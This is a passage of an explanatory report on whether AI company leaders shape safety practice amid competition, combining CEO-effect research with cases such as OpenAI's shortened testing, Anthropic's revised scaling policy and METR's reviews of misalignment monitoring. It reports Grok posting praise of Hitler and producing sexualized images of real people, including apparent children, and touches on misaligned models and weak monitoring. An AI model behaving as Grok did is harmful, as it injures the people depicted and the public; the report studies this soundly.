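Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, which are the enmity between leaders and the value of a head start. Enmity has an exact definition, so in principle someone could measure it by asking a chief executive what chance of disaster he would accept to avoid losing to a rival who would win safely. But he would have good reason to give a low number. As for head starts, Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' work and learn from their mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies have much less reason to race.

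The models also mostly concern catastrophes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Competition generally leads businesses that use an AI model to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The company that supplies the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, may still spend too little because its customers get part of the benefit.

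Real people may not behave as mathematical models of competition assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between a safe step and an unsafe one that takes them 50% further. People's choices varied more than those of AI models, which tended toward extremes. If leaders vary as much, a mathematical model that gives every company the same enmity or patience will miss some of what happens.

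Finally, each model treats a company as a single decision-maker with one set of aims. A founder may find it unbearable to lose to a particular rival, while a researcher who could work at either company hardly minds. Investors who own shares in both may not care at all who wins. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as if they sought only profit can be self-fulfilling. They think the people who run, fund and staff these companies do care about the effects of their products, and that this mostly encourages caution. A chief executive's hostility toward a rival affects the company's decisions only to the extent that the board and staff go along with it, and these models include neither.

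## How much does a chief executive matter in other industries?

Formal models of AI races assume that a company does what its leader wants. Economists and management researchers have examined how far this is true of ordinary companies, where they can compare thousands of chief executives instead of five AI company leaders. Their main difficulty is that leaders aren't assigned to companies at random. If companies with bold leaders make bold moves, the leaders may have caused the moves, or the boards may have already wanted bold moves and hired people who would make them.

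### Managers who change companies

Researchers can't separate a manager's influence from a company's own habits if they observe the manager at only one company. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) therefore followed slightly over 500 senior managers who each worked for at least two large US companies between 1969 and 1999, and stayed at least three years at each. They estimated how each company would normally behave, given the year and conditions such as its size and cash flow. Then they checked whether the first company's deviations from that estimate under a manager reappeared at the manager's second company.

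Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether boards had already begun a new policy and then hired a manager who seemed to suit it. If so, the change should show up before the manager arrived, so they repeated the calculation for the three years before each arrival.

| Decision or result | Share of the departure that reappeared at the second company | Same calculation, before the manager arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
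| Dividends | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Research and development | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Number of acquisitions | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Return on assets | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Capital investment | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If a manager's first company bought one more firm a year than expected, the manager's second company bought about half a firm a year more than expected, but only after the manager arrived. Patterns in routine capital investment hardly carried over from the first company to the second.

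This is much better evidence than a simple correlation, but Bertrand and Schoar don't claim to have measured a causal effect. A board that wants acquisitions can hire a chief executive with a record of making them, and the acquisitions that follow would then reflect the board's plan.

Chief executives also shared their influence with other managers. Differences between companies, years and business conditions explained 78 percent of the variation in research spending. Adding the identity of the chief executives raised this to 79 percent, and adding finance chiefs and other senior managers raised it to 83 percent.

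### Chief executives who die or fall ill

When a chief executive dies or becomes seriously ill, the company loses its leader at a time the board did not choose. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, used such departures to test whether new leaders bring new policies. If they do, a company's policies should swing more than usual after an unplanned change of leader, upward in some companies and downward in others. The study found no unusual swings. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style*, which Small (2011) introduced on Harvard's corporate governance forum, covered 8,615 US companies from 1990 to 2007 and found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability.

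Policies did swing after other departures, such as dismissals, and they swung more when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues suggest that leaders' styles do have effects, but that boards anticipate those effects. On this reading, the chief executive carries out a change that the board has already decided on.

A study of Danish companies gives chief executives more credit. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the accounts of 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012 with hospital records. A stay in hospital changes how much of the leader's attention a company gets, while the leader and the company stay the same, so the way boards choose leaders can't explain the result. A ten-day stay lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 percent of its average. (The true absence is longer than ten days. Employees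 who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, against seven for those who spent none.)

Bennedsen and colleagues tested other explanations for their results. Trouble at a company might make its leader ill, so they looked separately at illnesses that doctors don't link to stress. Leaders might put off treatment until business was slow, so they also looked at only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The effect remained in both tests. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large. These estimates are not very precise, though. The 2012 draft, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, used fewer companies and found a 4 percent fall in profitability, with no detectable effect for other managers.

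The Danish and American results are compatible, because a company can do worse while its leader is away and still follow much the same policies under a different leader. Bennedsen and colleagues compared a working chief executive with a missing one, whereas Fee and colleagues compared one chief executive with the next. The second comparison is more relevant to whether someone else in Altman's or Amodei's job would have released models later or tested them longer, which is what matters in an AI race.

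Investors think it matters who runs a company. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied how share prices moved when chief executives died. Prices tended to rise when the chief executive was old, and the size of the reaction predicted how the company's operating performance would change. They conclude that chief executives are important and that many of them reduce their companies' value.

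### Skill or luck

Management researchers often try to estimate the CEO effect, the share of differences in company results that can be attributed to who is chief executive. They take many years of profits, remove the variation explained by the year, the industry and the company, and see how much of the rest lines up with changes of leader. Most estimates have been near 15 percent.

In *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza defends a test he published in 2014. He kept the real list of companies, chief executives and dates, but replaced the profits with random numbers. The chief executives couldn't have influenced these numbers, so the CEO effect should have been zero. The usual method gave an average CEO effect of 13.3 percent, against 17.7 percent with the real profits. Fitza concluded that the part clearly distinguishable from chance was only 4 or 5 percent.

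The method finds an effect in random numbers because most chief executives don't stay long. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years, which is about 5.6 years each. The average of five or six random numbers is rarely exactly zero, and the method credits whatever is left over to the person in charge. The expected size of the error is easy to work out:

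(3,627 − 1,399) / 20,348 = 10.9 percent.

Quigley and Graffin got 11.0 percent from their random data.

They agree that the error exists but think Fitza corrected it badly. A standard adjustment for the number of chief executives reduces the effect to zero in the random data and 13 percent in the real data. They prefer a multilevel model, which estimates how much chief executives vary as a group instead of fitting a separate number to each. It gives 21.8 percent for real profits and 0.1 percent for random ones.

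They admit that this does not remove luck that coincides with one person's time in office. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. They expect such luck to cancel out across many chief executives, because it hides some real differences and creates some false ones.

This last argument is wrong, because the CEO effect measures the spread of results. Suppose half of all chief executives add two points to their company's returns and half subtract two, and luck independently adds or subtracts another two for as long as each is in charge. The four equally likely results are +4, 0, 0 and −4. Luck has doubled the average squared difference from zero, from 4 to 8, and the method would attribute all 8 to leadership.

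In his reply, Fitza reports that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. His first test assumed that luck in one year was independent of luck in any other, and a multilevel model can filter out that kind of luck. Luck that lasts for years, such as taking over just before a product becomes popular, is much harder to tell from skill. The estimated CEO effect therefore depends on how long one assumes luck lasts.

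Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, describe a newer method that gives a still larger figure. The estimates for profitability now run from almost nothing to over a third:

| Method | CEO effect on profitability |
| --- | --- |
| Fitza's 2014 estimate, after subtracting chance | 4–5% |
| Quigley and Graffin, usual method with adjustment | 13% |
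| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 22% |
| Newer method, comparing each leader with the one before | 38.5% |

Even the low estimates imply that chief executives matter. In Quigley and Graffin's data, companies earned an average return on assets of 4.6 percent. A CEO effect of 21.8 percent means that a typical chief executive raises or lowers that return by about 3.7 percentage points. An effect of 5 percent would still mean about 1.8 points.

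Profits depend on much besides the leader's choices, so Wernicke and colleagues studied ratings of corporate social responsibility, which leaders control more directly. These ratings cover what companies do for employees, communities and the environment beyond what the law requires. Chief executives accounted for about 30 percent of the differences in ratings, and the figure was similar when the researchers looked only at changes of leader with outside causes. Safety investment at an AI company is also largely voluntary, so this is probably the closest comparison among studies of the CEO effect.

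However, the 30 percent comes from the newer method, which tends to give high numbers. Suppose three successive leaders score 5, 10 and 12. Older methods measure the second leader's effect against the company's average of 9, which gives 1 point, while the newer one measures it against her predecessor's score, which gives 5. Since the same method gave 38.5 percent for profits in another study, the 30 percent doesn't show that leaders control their company's conduct more than its profits.

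### Overconfidence and narcissism

The finance economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate judged whether chief executives were overconfident by how they handled their own stock options, which are rights to buy company shares at a fixed price. A chief executive already depends on the company for his salary and reputation, so a cautious one cashes in his options when he can make a good profit. They counted those who held on as overconfident. In one study they followed executives from company to company, much as Bertrand and Schoar did. Overconfident chief executives made more acquisitions, especially when their companies had enough cash to pay without going to outside investors.

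If the same is true in AI, Zuckerberg has more room to act on overconfidence than Altman does, because Meta has large advertising profits to spend and OpenAI has to keep raising money. But investors can be overconfident too. The measure would work poorly for company founders, who may hold on to their shares to keep control.

Narcissism is harder to measure, since few chief executives would sit a personality test for a researcher. Junge et al. (2024), in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, use a definition that combines a grandiose but fragile sense of self with a preoccupation with success and a demand for admiration. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, looked for signs of it in public documents on 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004:

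- how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report
- how prominently he appeared in the company's press releases
- how often he said "I", "me" or "my" in interviews, as opposed to "we"
- how much more he earned than the company's second-highest-paid executive

The chief executives who scored high changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had more extreme results, both good and bad, but did no better or worse on average. An investor who owns shares in many companies could tolerate that, because the gains offset the losses, but it is worse for the public if one of the bad results is a catastrophe.

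These signs are indirect. A press office decides how to write a press release, and a large gap in pay may mean that the chief executive dominates the board, not that he admires himself. The pay measure would not work for Amodei, because Anthropic's seven founders hold nearly equal stakes. A method that finds a tendency among 111 people is also not a sound way to diagnose one of them.

Experienced directors may do little to restrain a narcissistic chief executive. In a study of 300 large US companies from 1997 to 2006, described in INSEAD Knowledge, narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from companies where they had worked and paid less attention to what their fellow directors had seen elsewhere. The most narcissistic sometimes seemed to do the opposite of what those directors had seen.

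### Pay and safety

Boards often give chief executives stock options to make them less cautious. An option to buy a share at $100 is worth $50 if the price rises to $150, and nothing if it falls to $50. If a gamble is equally likely to lead to either price, a shareholder gains nothing on average, but the option holder gains $25.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak studied whether paying chief executives in stock options affects product safety, following 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2004 to 2011. Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, reports that the larger the share of options in a chief executive's pay over two years, the more likely the company was to recall a product in the following year. The researchers think that options lead chief executives to make aggressive decisions rather than thorough ones, making mistakes in design,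 production and distribution more likely. The link was strongest for chief executives new to the job.

Founders were "more or less immune" to the effect of options, perhaps because they want to protect the company whatever they are paid. NC State, a university in North Carolina, summarized the result more modestly, saying that the link was weaker for founders. Either way, the finding concerns how founders respond to options and does not show that their companies make safer products.

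Adam Wowak suggests paying chief executives in shares, since they then lose money when a risk goes wrong. But owning shares may also make them slower to recall faulty products. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examines 2,144 medical device recalls by 50 companies from 2002 to 2015. Companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes took longer to recall faulty devices, and the difference was greater for the most dangerous faults. According to *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, owning two percentage points more of the company was associated with 26 more days of delay. Amodei's stake in Anthropic was about 1.4 percent, and Musk's share of SpaceX is far bigger.

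Waiting also cost shareholders more, because share prices fell further after late recalls. Ujjal Mukherjee, one of the researchers, told the Gies College of Business (2023) that "the waiting game doesn't ultimately work" and that boards may need to watch executives with large stakes more closely. His first claim may be too optimistic, because the data include only faults that ended in a recall and so leave out any company that waited and never had to recall anything.

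*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* has the best evidence that pay itself affects safety. The study covers 1,916 US companies from 2000 to 2018 and measures how much each chief executive's wealth would grow if the share price became more volatile. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 6.7 percent more violations of workplace rules, including health and safety rules. The average company had about 0.4 violations a year, so the increase is about one extra violation per company every 37 years.

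In 2005 a new accounting rule made companies count stock options as an expense, and many cut back on them. The rule had nothing to do with workplace safety, yet safety violations fell. The researchers traced the link between options and violations to lower spending on safety and heavier workloads. Companies with many violations were also more profitable, which may be why boards accepted this kind of pay. Options and violations were less closely linked where directors had fewer other commitments and so more time to supervise.

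### Which findings carry over to AI companies

Several findings suggest that leaders have more influence at AI companies than at most others. In Denmark, a chief executive's absence did more damage in fast-growing companies, in industries with highly educated staff, and where power was concentrated, as in family firms and companies without a board. Frontier AI companies are growing very fast and employ many scientists, and founders control several of them. Acquisitions were also among the decisions that managers tended to handle the same way when they changed companies. Releasing a new model is more like an acquisition than routine investment, because it is a large, occasional decision that a company's leaders have to approve.

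Size, however, may reduce how much a chief executive matters at an AI company. The average Danish company in the 2012 draft had sales of about $25 million a year, which is less than Anthropic has to pay for computing every few hours. The head of a company that size can oversee most of what goes on there, but nobody can do that at Google or OpenAI.

Founder control makes it hard to apply the American results. Bertrand and Schoar could only study people who moved between companies, and Zuckerberg has run only his own company. Fee and colleagues' explanation depends on boards choosing a direction and then finding someone to follow it. At SpaceX and Meta, the chief executive has the votes to choose the board, so a finding that boards set the direction is little help in understanding Musk or Zuckerberg. The research on options also gives little reason to expect that changing a founder's pay would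 make him more careful.

Estimates of the CEO effect leave out a leader's influence on rival companies, which could matter a great deal in a race. To isolate a leader's contribution, researchers first remove changes that affected the whole industry. This is reasonable when an industry has hundreds of companies and no single leader can move it. But if Altman released a product and every rival sped up in response, researchers would treat the acceleration as an industry trend and attribute none of it to him. Averages are also of little help with so few companies. Even if researchers agreed that the CEO effect was 20 percent, a particular AI leader could matter far more or far less.

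The findings on safety apply least well to the worst risks from AI, because all of this research relies on harms that happened often enough to count. Patients and doctors report faulty medical devices, the FDA can press for a recall, and investors punish delay. Inspectors fine companies that break workplace rules. If an AI company cuts its testing without consequence, researchers have no recall or fine to study. The workplace study is still the closest parallel, because employees bore the harm while the companies that harmed them tended to earn more.

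## Have leaders' decisions changed safety work and release dates at AI companies?

There are no recalls or fines to count, so most of the evidence on how AI company leaders affect safety comes from individual decisions that reporters, former employees and the companies themselves have described. Some of these decisions held back a model and others rushed one out, and rivals did not always respond as the leader had hoped.

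### One chatbot held back, another hurried out

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude. Amodei and his colleagues used it for safety research but did not release it, partly because they feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that its model was no longer so far ahead of what people could already use. It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic, but ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot, and Anthropic went on to sell mainly to businesses.

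Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have slowed other companies. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's staff had heard rumors of a chatbot at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly for that reason. If so, OpenAI was racing against a product that Anthropic had decided not to sell. Anthropic had not announced that decision, so to outsiders it seemed about to launch.

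Google had been cautious too. It demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from most of the public. When staff asked about this caution after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders told them that the company had more reputation to lose than a startup. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Page and Brin came back to review the company's plans. The newspaper also described an internal presentation that proposed a "green lane" for faster ethics reviews and a "recalibrated" level of acceptable risk.

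Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and released it in March. Bloomberg reported that the head of one review team had overruled her staff, who thought Bard was not ready. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after Bard made a factual error about a telescope in an advertisement. Investors were reacting to that error, so the loss is not evidence that they punish weak safety work.

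Soon after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing, Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know, speaking of Google, that "we made them dance". He had set out to make Google move faster, and he succeeded. Sundar Pichai ran Google both before and after ChatGPT appeared, so a change of leader can't explain why Google stopped waiting to release its own chatbot.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

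In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, would lead the team doing this work, called Superalignment.

The wording was open to interpretation. OpenAI could have kept a promise that sounded like a fifth of its effort while the team's share of its computing power fell far below that. Suppose OpenAI gave the team a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023 and nothing more, while its total stock tripled every year (an invented rate). The team's share would fall from 20 percent to less than 7 percent after one year, about 2 percent after two, and less than 1 percent after three.

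OpenAI apparently didn't keep the pledge even on that reading. In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team never came close to getting 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, left in the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team and spread its work among other groups.

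OpenAI's leaders chose to use the chips for other things, and what the company mainly lost was people. Leike went to Anthropic. A 2025 profile of Amodei in Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Anthropic had hired at least half a dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI, some of whom had accused former employers of drifting from their safety commitments. Amodei's race to the top relies on this kind of pressure. But the pressure did not bring the computing power back, and OpenAI remained one of the leading companies.

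### Less time to test

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. It spent much less time testing later models. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed the main safety tests of GPT-4o through in one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

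In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to test a new OpenAI model now had days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. A week of testing in 2025 could therefore cover more than a week in 2022, but automated tests do little to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The reports mostly describe pressure from OpenAI's leaders in general, so it is unclear how many of these deadlines Altman set himself.

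Google was also hurrying. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the first document on the model's safety tests.

Amodei faced a similar choice in February 2025, when Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and close to completing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff told him that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The testers offered to work through the night and finish testing in 72 hours to keep the release on schedule, but he told them that they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

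Amodei called even this brief delay "painful". OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so a week could easily decide who launches first. This account comes largely from Amodei and his staff, and a week's delay is a small sacrifice. But Amodei's part in the decision is unusually clear, because his testers had offered him a way to keep to the schedule and he refused it. It also helped that Anthropic had a written rule from 2023 on what it would do if a model could help people build such weapons.

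### Safety at xAI

In May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would each publish a framework for managing the most severe risks of their models. xAI published a draft in February 2025 but missed its own May deadline for the final version. In July it released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models, without the report on safety tests that usually accompanies such a release. That same week, after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok posted praise of Hitler on Musk's social network, X.

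Around the start of 2026, X users used Grok to produce sexualized pictures of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million such images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the feature. In February 2026, a former employee told The Verge that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. Former employees can have grudges, but this account is consistent with what Musk has often said publicly about other companies' chatbots.

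Of these cases, xAI's shows a leader's personal influence most clearly. Neither customers nor competitors were demanding a chatbot with fewer of these restraints, and xAI's larger rivals did not copy it. The company suffered little for its choices. It announced $20 billion in new investment in January 2026, during the scandal over the pictures.

Criticism from other companies may have had some effect on xAI. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the release of Grok 4 without safety documents, and xAI published both a report on the model and its final framework in August 2025. Outsiders can tell that a report is missing more easily than they can tell whether the tests were run well.

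### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter protections if a model passed a certain capability level, for example by giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic had to have these protections in place before it went further, and it promised to pause if it couldn't do so in time. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a third version that doesn't contain this promise.

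Amodei and the board unanimously approved the change, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that making unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its capability levels had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that they are clearly safe, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous. A long laboratory trial might settle the question, but newer models arrive before it ends. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described security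 good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that a company that has promised to pause when a model reaches a certain level has a strong incentive to decide that the model has not reached it. This incentive matters a good deal when the tests are so ambiguous and the company judges the results itself.

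Anthropic's old pledge had exceptions, although news reports described it as absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, criticize the company for letting people think the commitment was firmer than it was.

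Anthropic kept its existing protections but changed what it will do about stronger models. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals did less. It now starts with a lower standard, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Security strong enough to keep foreign governments from stealing a model has become a recommendation for the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

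These changes fit the view that competition decides what a company does. Anthropic writes that it could maintain its current safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs" but might not be able to do the same with the next ones. But a leader who cared less about safety might not have adopted even the current ones. Amodei, who says he cares a great deal about safety, kept the safeguards Anthropic could manage alone and made most of the rest depend on others. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that both he and Hassabis had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

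Breaking its commitments mainly hurt Anthropic's credibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz gives the company credit for breaking them openly instead of waiting until a release and doing it quietly. But even breaking them openly leads people to trust its next promise less. Williams and Freund also point out that if Anthropic never pauses, the world loses a costly and therefore believable signal that the company thinks the danger is real, which might have pushed governments to act. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high, then justifying the model's release anyway, would not have the same effect.

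### What can outsiders measure?

Companies seldom disclose how much of their computing power or staff time goes to safety, and the available figures are hard to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's plans for AGI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on which jobs are classed as safety work.

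*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Better ways to train models on human feedback | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Reliable behavior in unusual situations | 10 |
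| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Whether models seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building deceptive models on purpose, to study them | 1 |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Limiting the harm a disloyal model could do | 0 |

The largest topic, training on human feedback, also has the most obvious commercial value. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and keeps them from insulting customers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three topics that do little for their reputation, products or legal position: safe designs, models deliberately made deceptive, and interactions among AI systems. They left the values of leaders and staff out of this analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topic. If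 leaders' concern for safety had much effect on research, companies should have published more on these unprofitable topics, but they published very little on them in these years. However, the count is now old and leaves out work the companies didn't publish.

The Future of Life Institute, the organization that Tegmark helped to found, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on safety. These are its overall grades for the companies whose leaders this report follows:

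| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |

The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it is not a neutral judge. Its experts rely mostly on what companies publish or tell them, so a company can raise its grade by writing better documents. Still, the companies' grades differ widely, and Anthropic came first both times. In the 2025 assessment, no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people.

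Outside evaluators with more access could in principle do better. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company had raised its estimate of the risk from "misaligned" models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its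 monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during the company's checks. Their finding makes it harder to judge leaders by results. If today's models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, a careful company and a careless one will both have clean records until the models become more capable.

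In November METR examined a different danger, AI that speeds up the development of more AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time METR had seen a lot of private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it means competition limits what the public can learn about safety even at a company that invites outside review.

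### Do rivals copy good practice?

Amodei's best evidence for a race to the top is still what recruits say about Anthropic's practices to the companies they turned down. He writes that customers and the press sometimes push rivals in the same way. He gives no names or numbers, so nobody else can check how often this happens or how much the other companies change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

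Safety frameworks are a better test because their publication dates are known. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and Anthropic presents this spread as a sign that its example worked.

But governments were pushing in the same direction. Britain asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where the sixteen companies made their promise, and several others published theirs shortly before the next summit, in February 2025. *Two Anthropics*, a post on a personal blog, raises the possibility that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure developed similar policies in parallel. Both explanations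 are probably partly right. The frameworks resemble Anthropic's in linking safeguards to levels of capability, which suggests the other companies borrowed from it, and the timing suggests the summits made them hurry.

The example probably had the most effect by shaping laws. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to have such frameworks, and all three drew on what companies had already written. xAI has to obey these laws even if Musk doesn't care what Anthropic does.

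Companies can also copy each other's excuses for relaxing safeguards. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its escape clause, OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. If imitation explains why good practices spread, it could explain this too, though OpenAI may have come up with the idea independently. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's retreat in 2026 will give others a reason to weaken their own promises.

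Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Williams and Freund welcome one of these, a promise to make a significant effort to match any rival that has clearly better safeguards at a comparable cost. If every company promised this, one company's improvement would spread to all, but one company would still have to improve first. If two companies each promise to adopt an expensive safeguard once the other does, both keep their word even if neither ever adopts it. Anthropic's new policy mostly commits it to following other companies, whereas its old policy committed it, at least on paper, to adopting safeguards first.

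The other objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race it wants to improve, which Amodei acknowledges. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one toward better safety practice and one toward AI far more capable than people. He considers this a bad trade because he believes the best safety practice is still nowhere near good enough. He adds that Amodei admits the method would also work, though less well, if Anthropic were in second place.

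The events of 2022 support this objection. Anthropic had no product and wanted to avoid a race, yet rumors of its chatbot apparently helped prompt OpenAI to release ChatGPT earlier. But Anthropic also built filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and it says some other companies have since installed similar ones. Nobody has found a way to compare a few months of acceleration with a better filter. The two effects may also change at different rates. *Two Anthropics* argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor. I don't find this obvious, because a company that keeps losing staff and customers to Anthropic has more reason to find out why.

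### Leaders or circumstances?

When a company changes its behavior under the same leader, something other than the leader's identity must be responsible. Google became less cautious after ChatGPT appeared, as did OpenAI when its testing shrank from months to days, and Anthropic between 2023 and 2026. All three kept their leaders while competition grew fiercer. Pichai, Altman and Amodei could have changed their minds, but it is unlikely that they all did so in the same direction for private reasons.

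Comparing companies at the same moment suggests that leaders' decisions do matter. In 2025 the companies all faced much the same rivals, so competition alone can't explain why Amodei delayed a model over a warning about weapons while Musk released one without a safety report.

The leaders may not have caused all the differences between these companies. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay for reliability. The head of the insurer AIG told Bloomberg Businessweek that he chose Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and on citing its sources accurately. Musk's chatbot developed on a social network where outrageous answers attract attention. The staff differ too. People who worry about AI have been moving to Anthropic since its founding, and Bloomberg Businessweek expected those who had left OpenAI over safety to object if Anthropic sidestepped its own commitments. A new chief executive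 at Anthropic would inherit these customers and employees and might have to behave rather like Amodei. But Amodei played a large part in attracting them, so some of their effect on the company is indirectly his.

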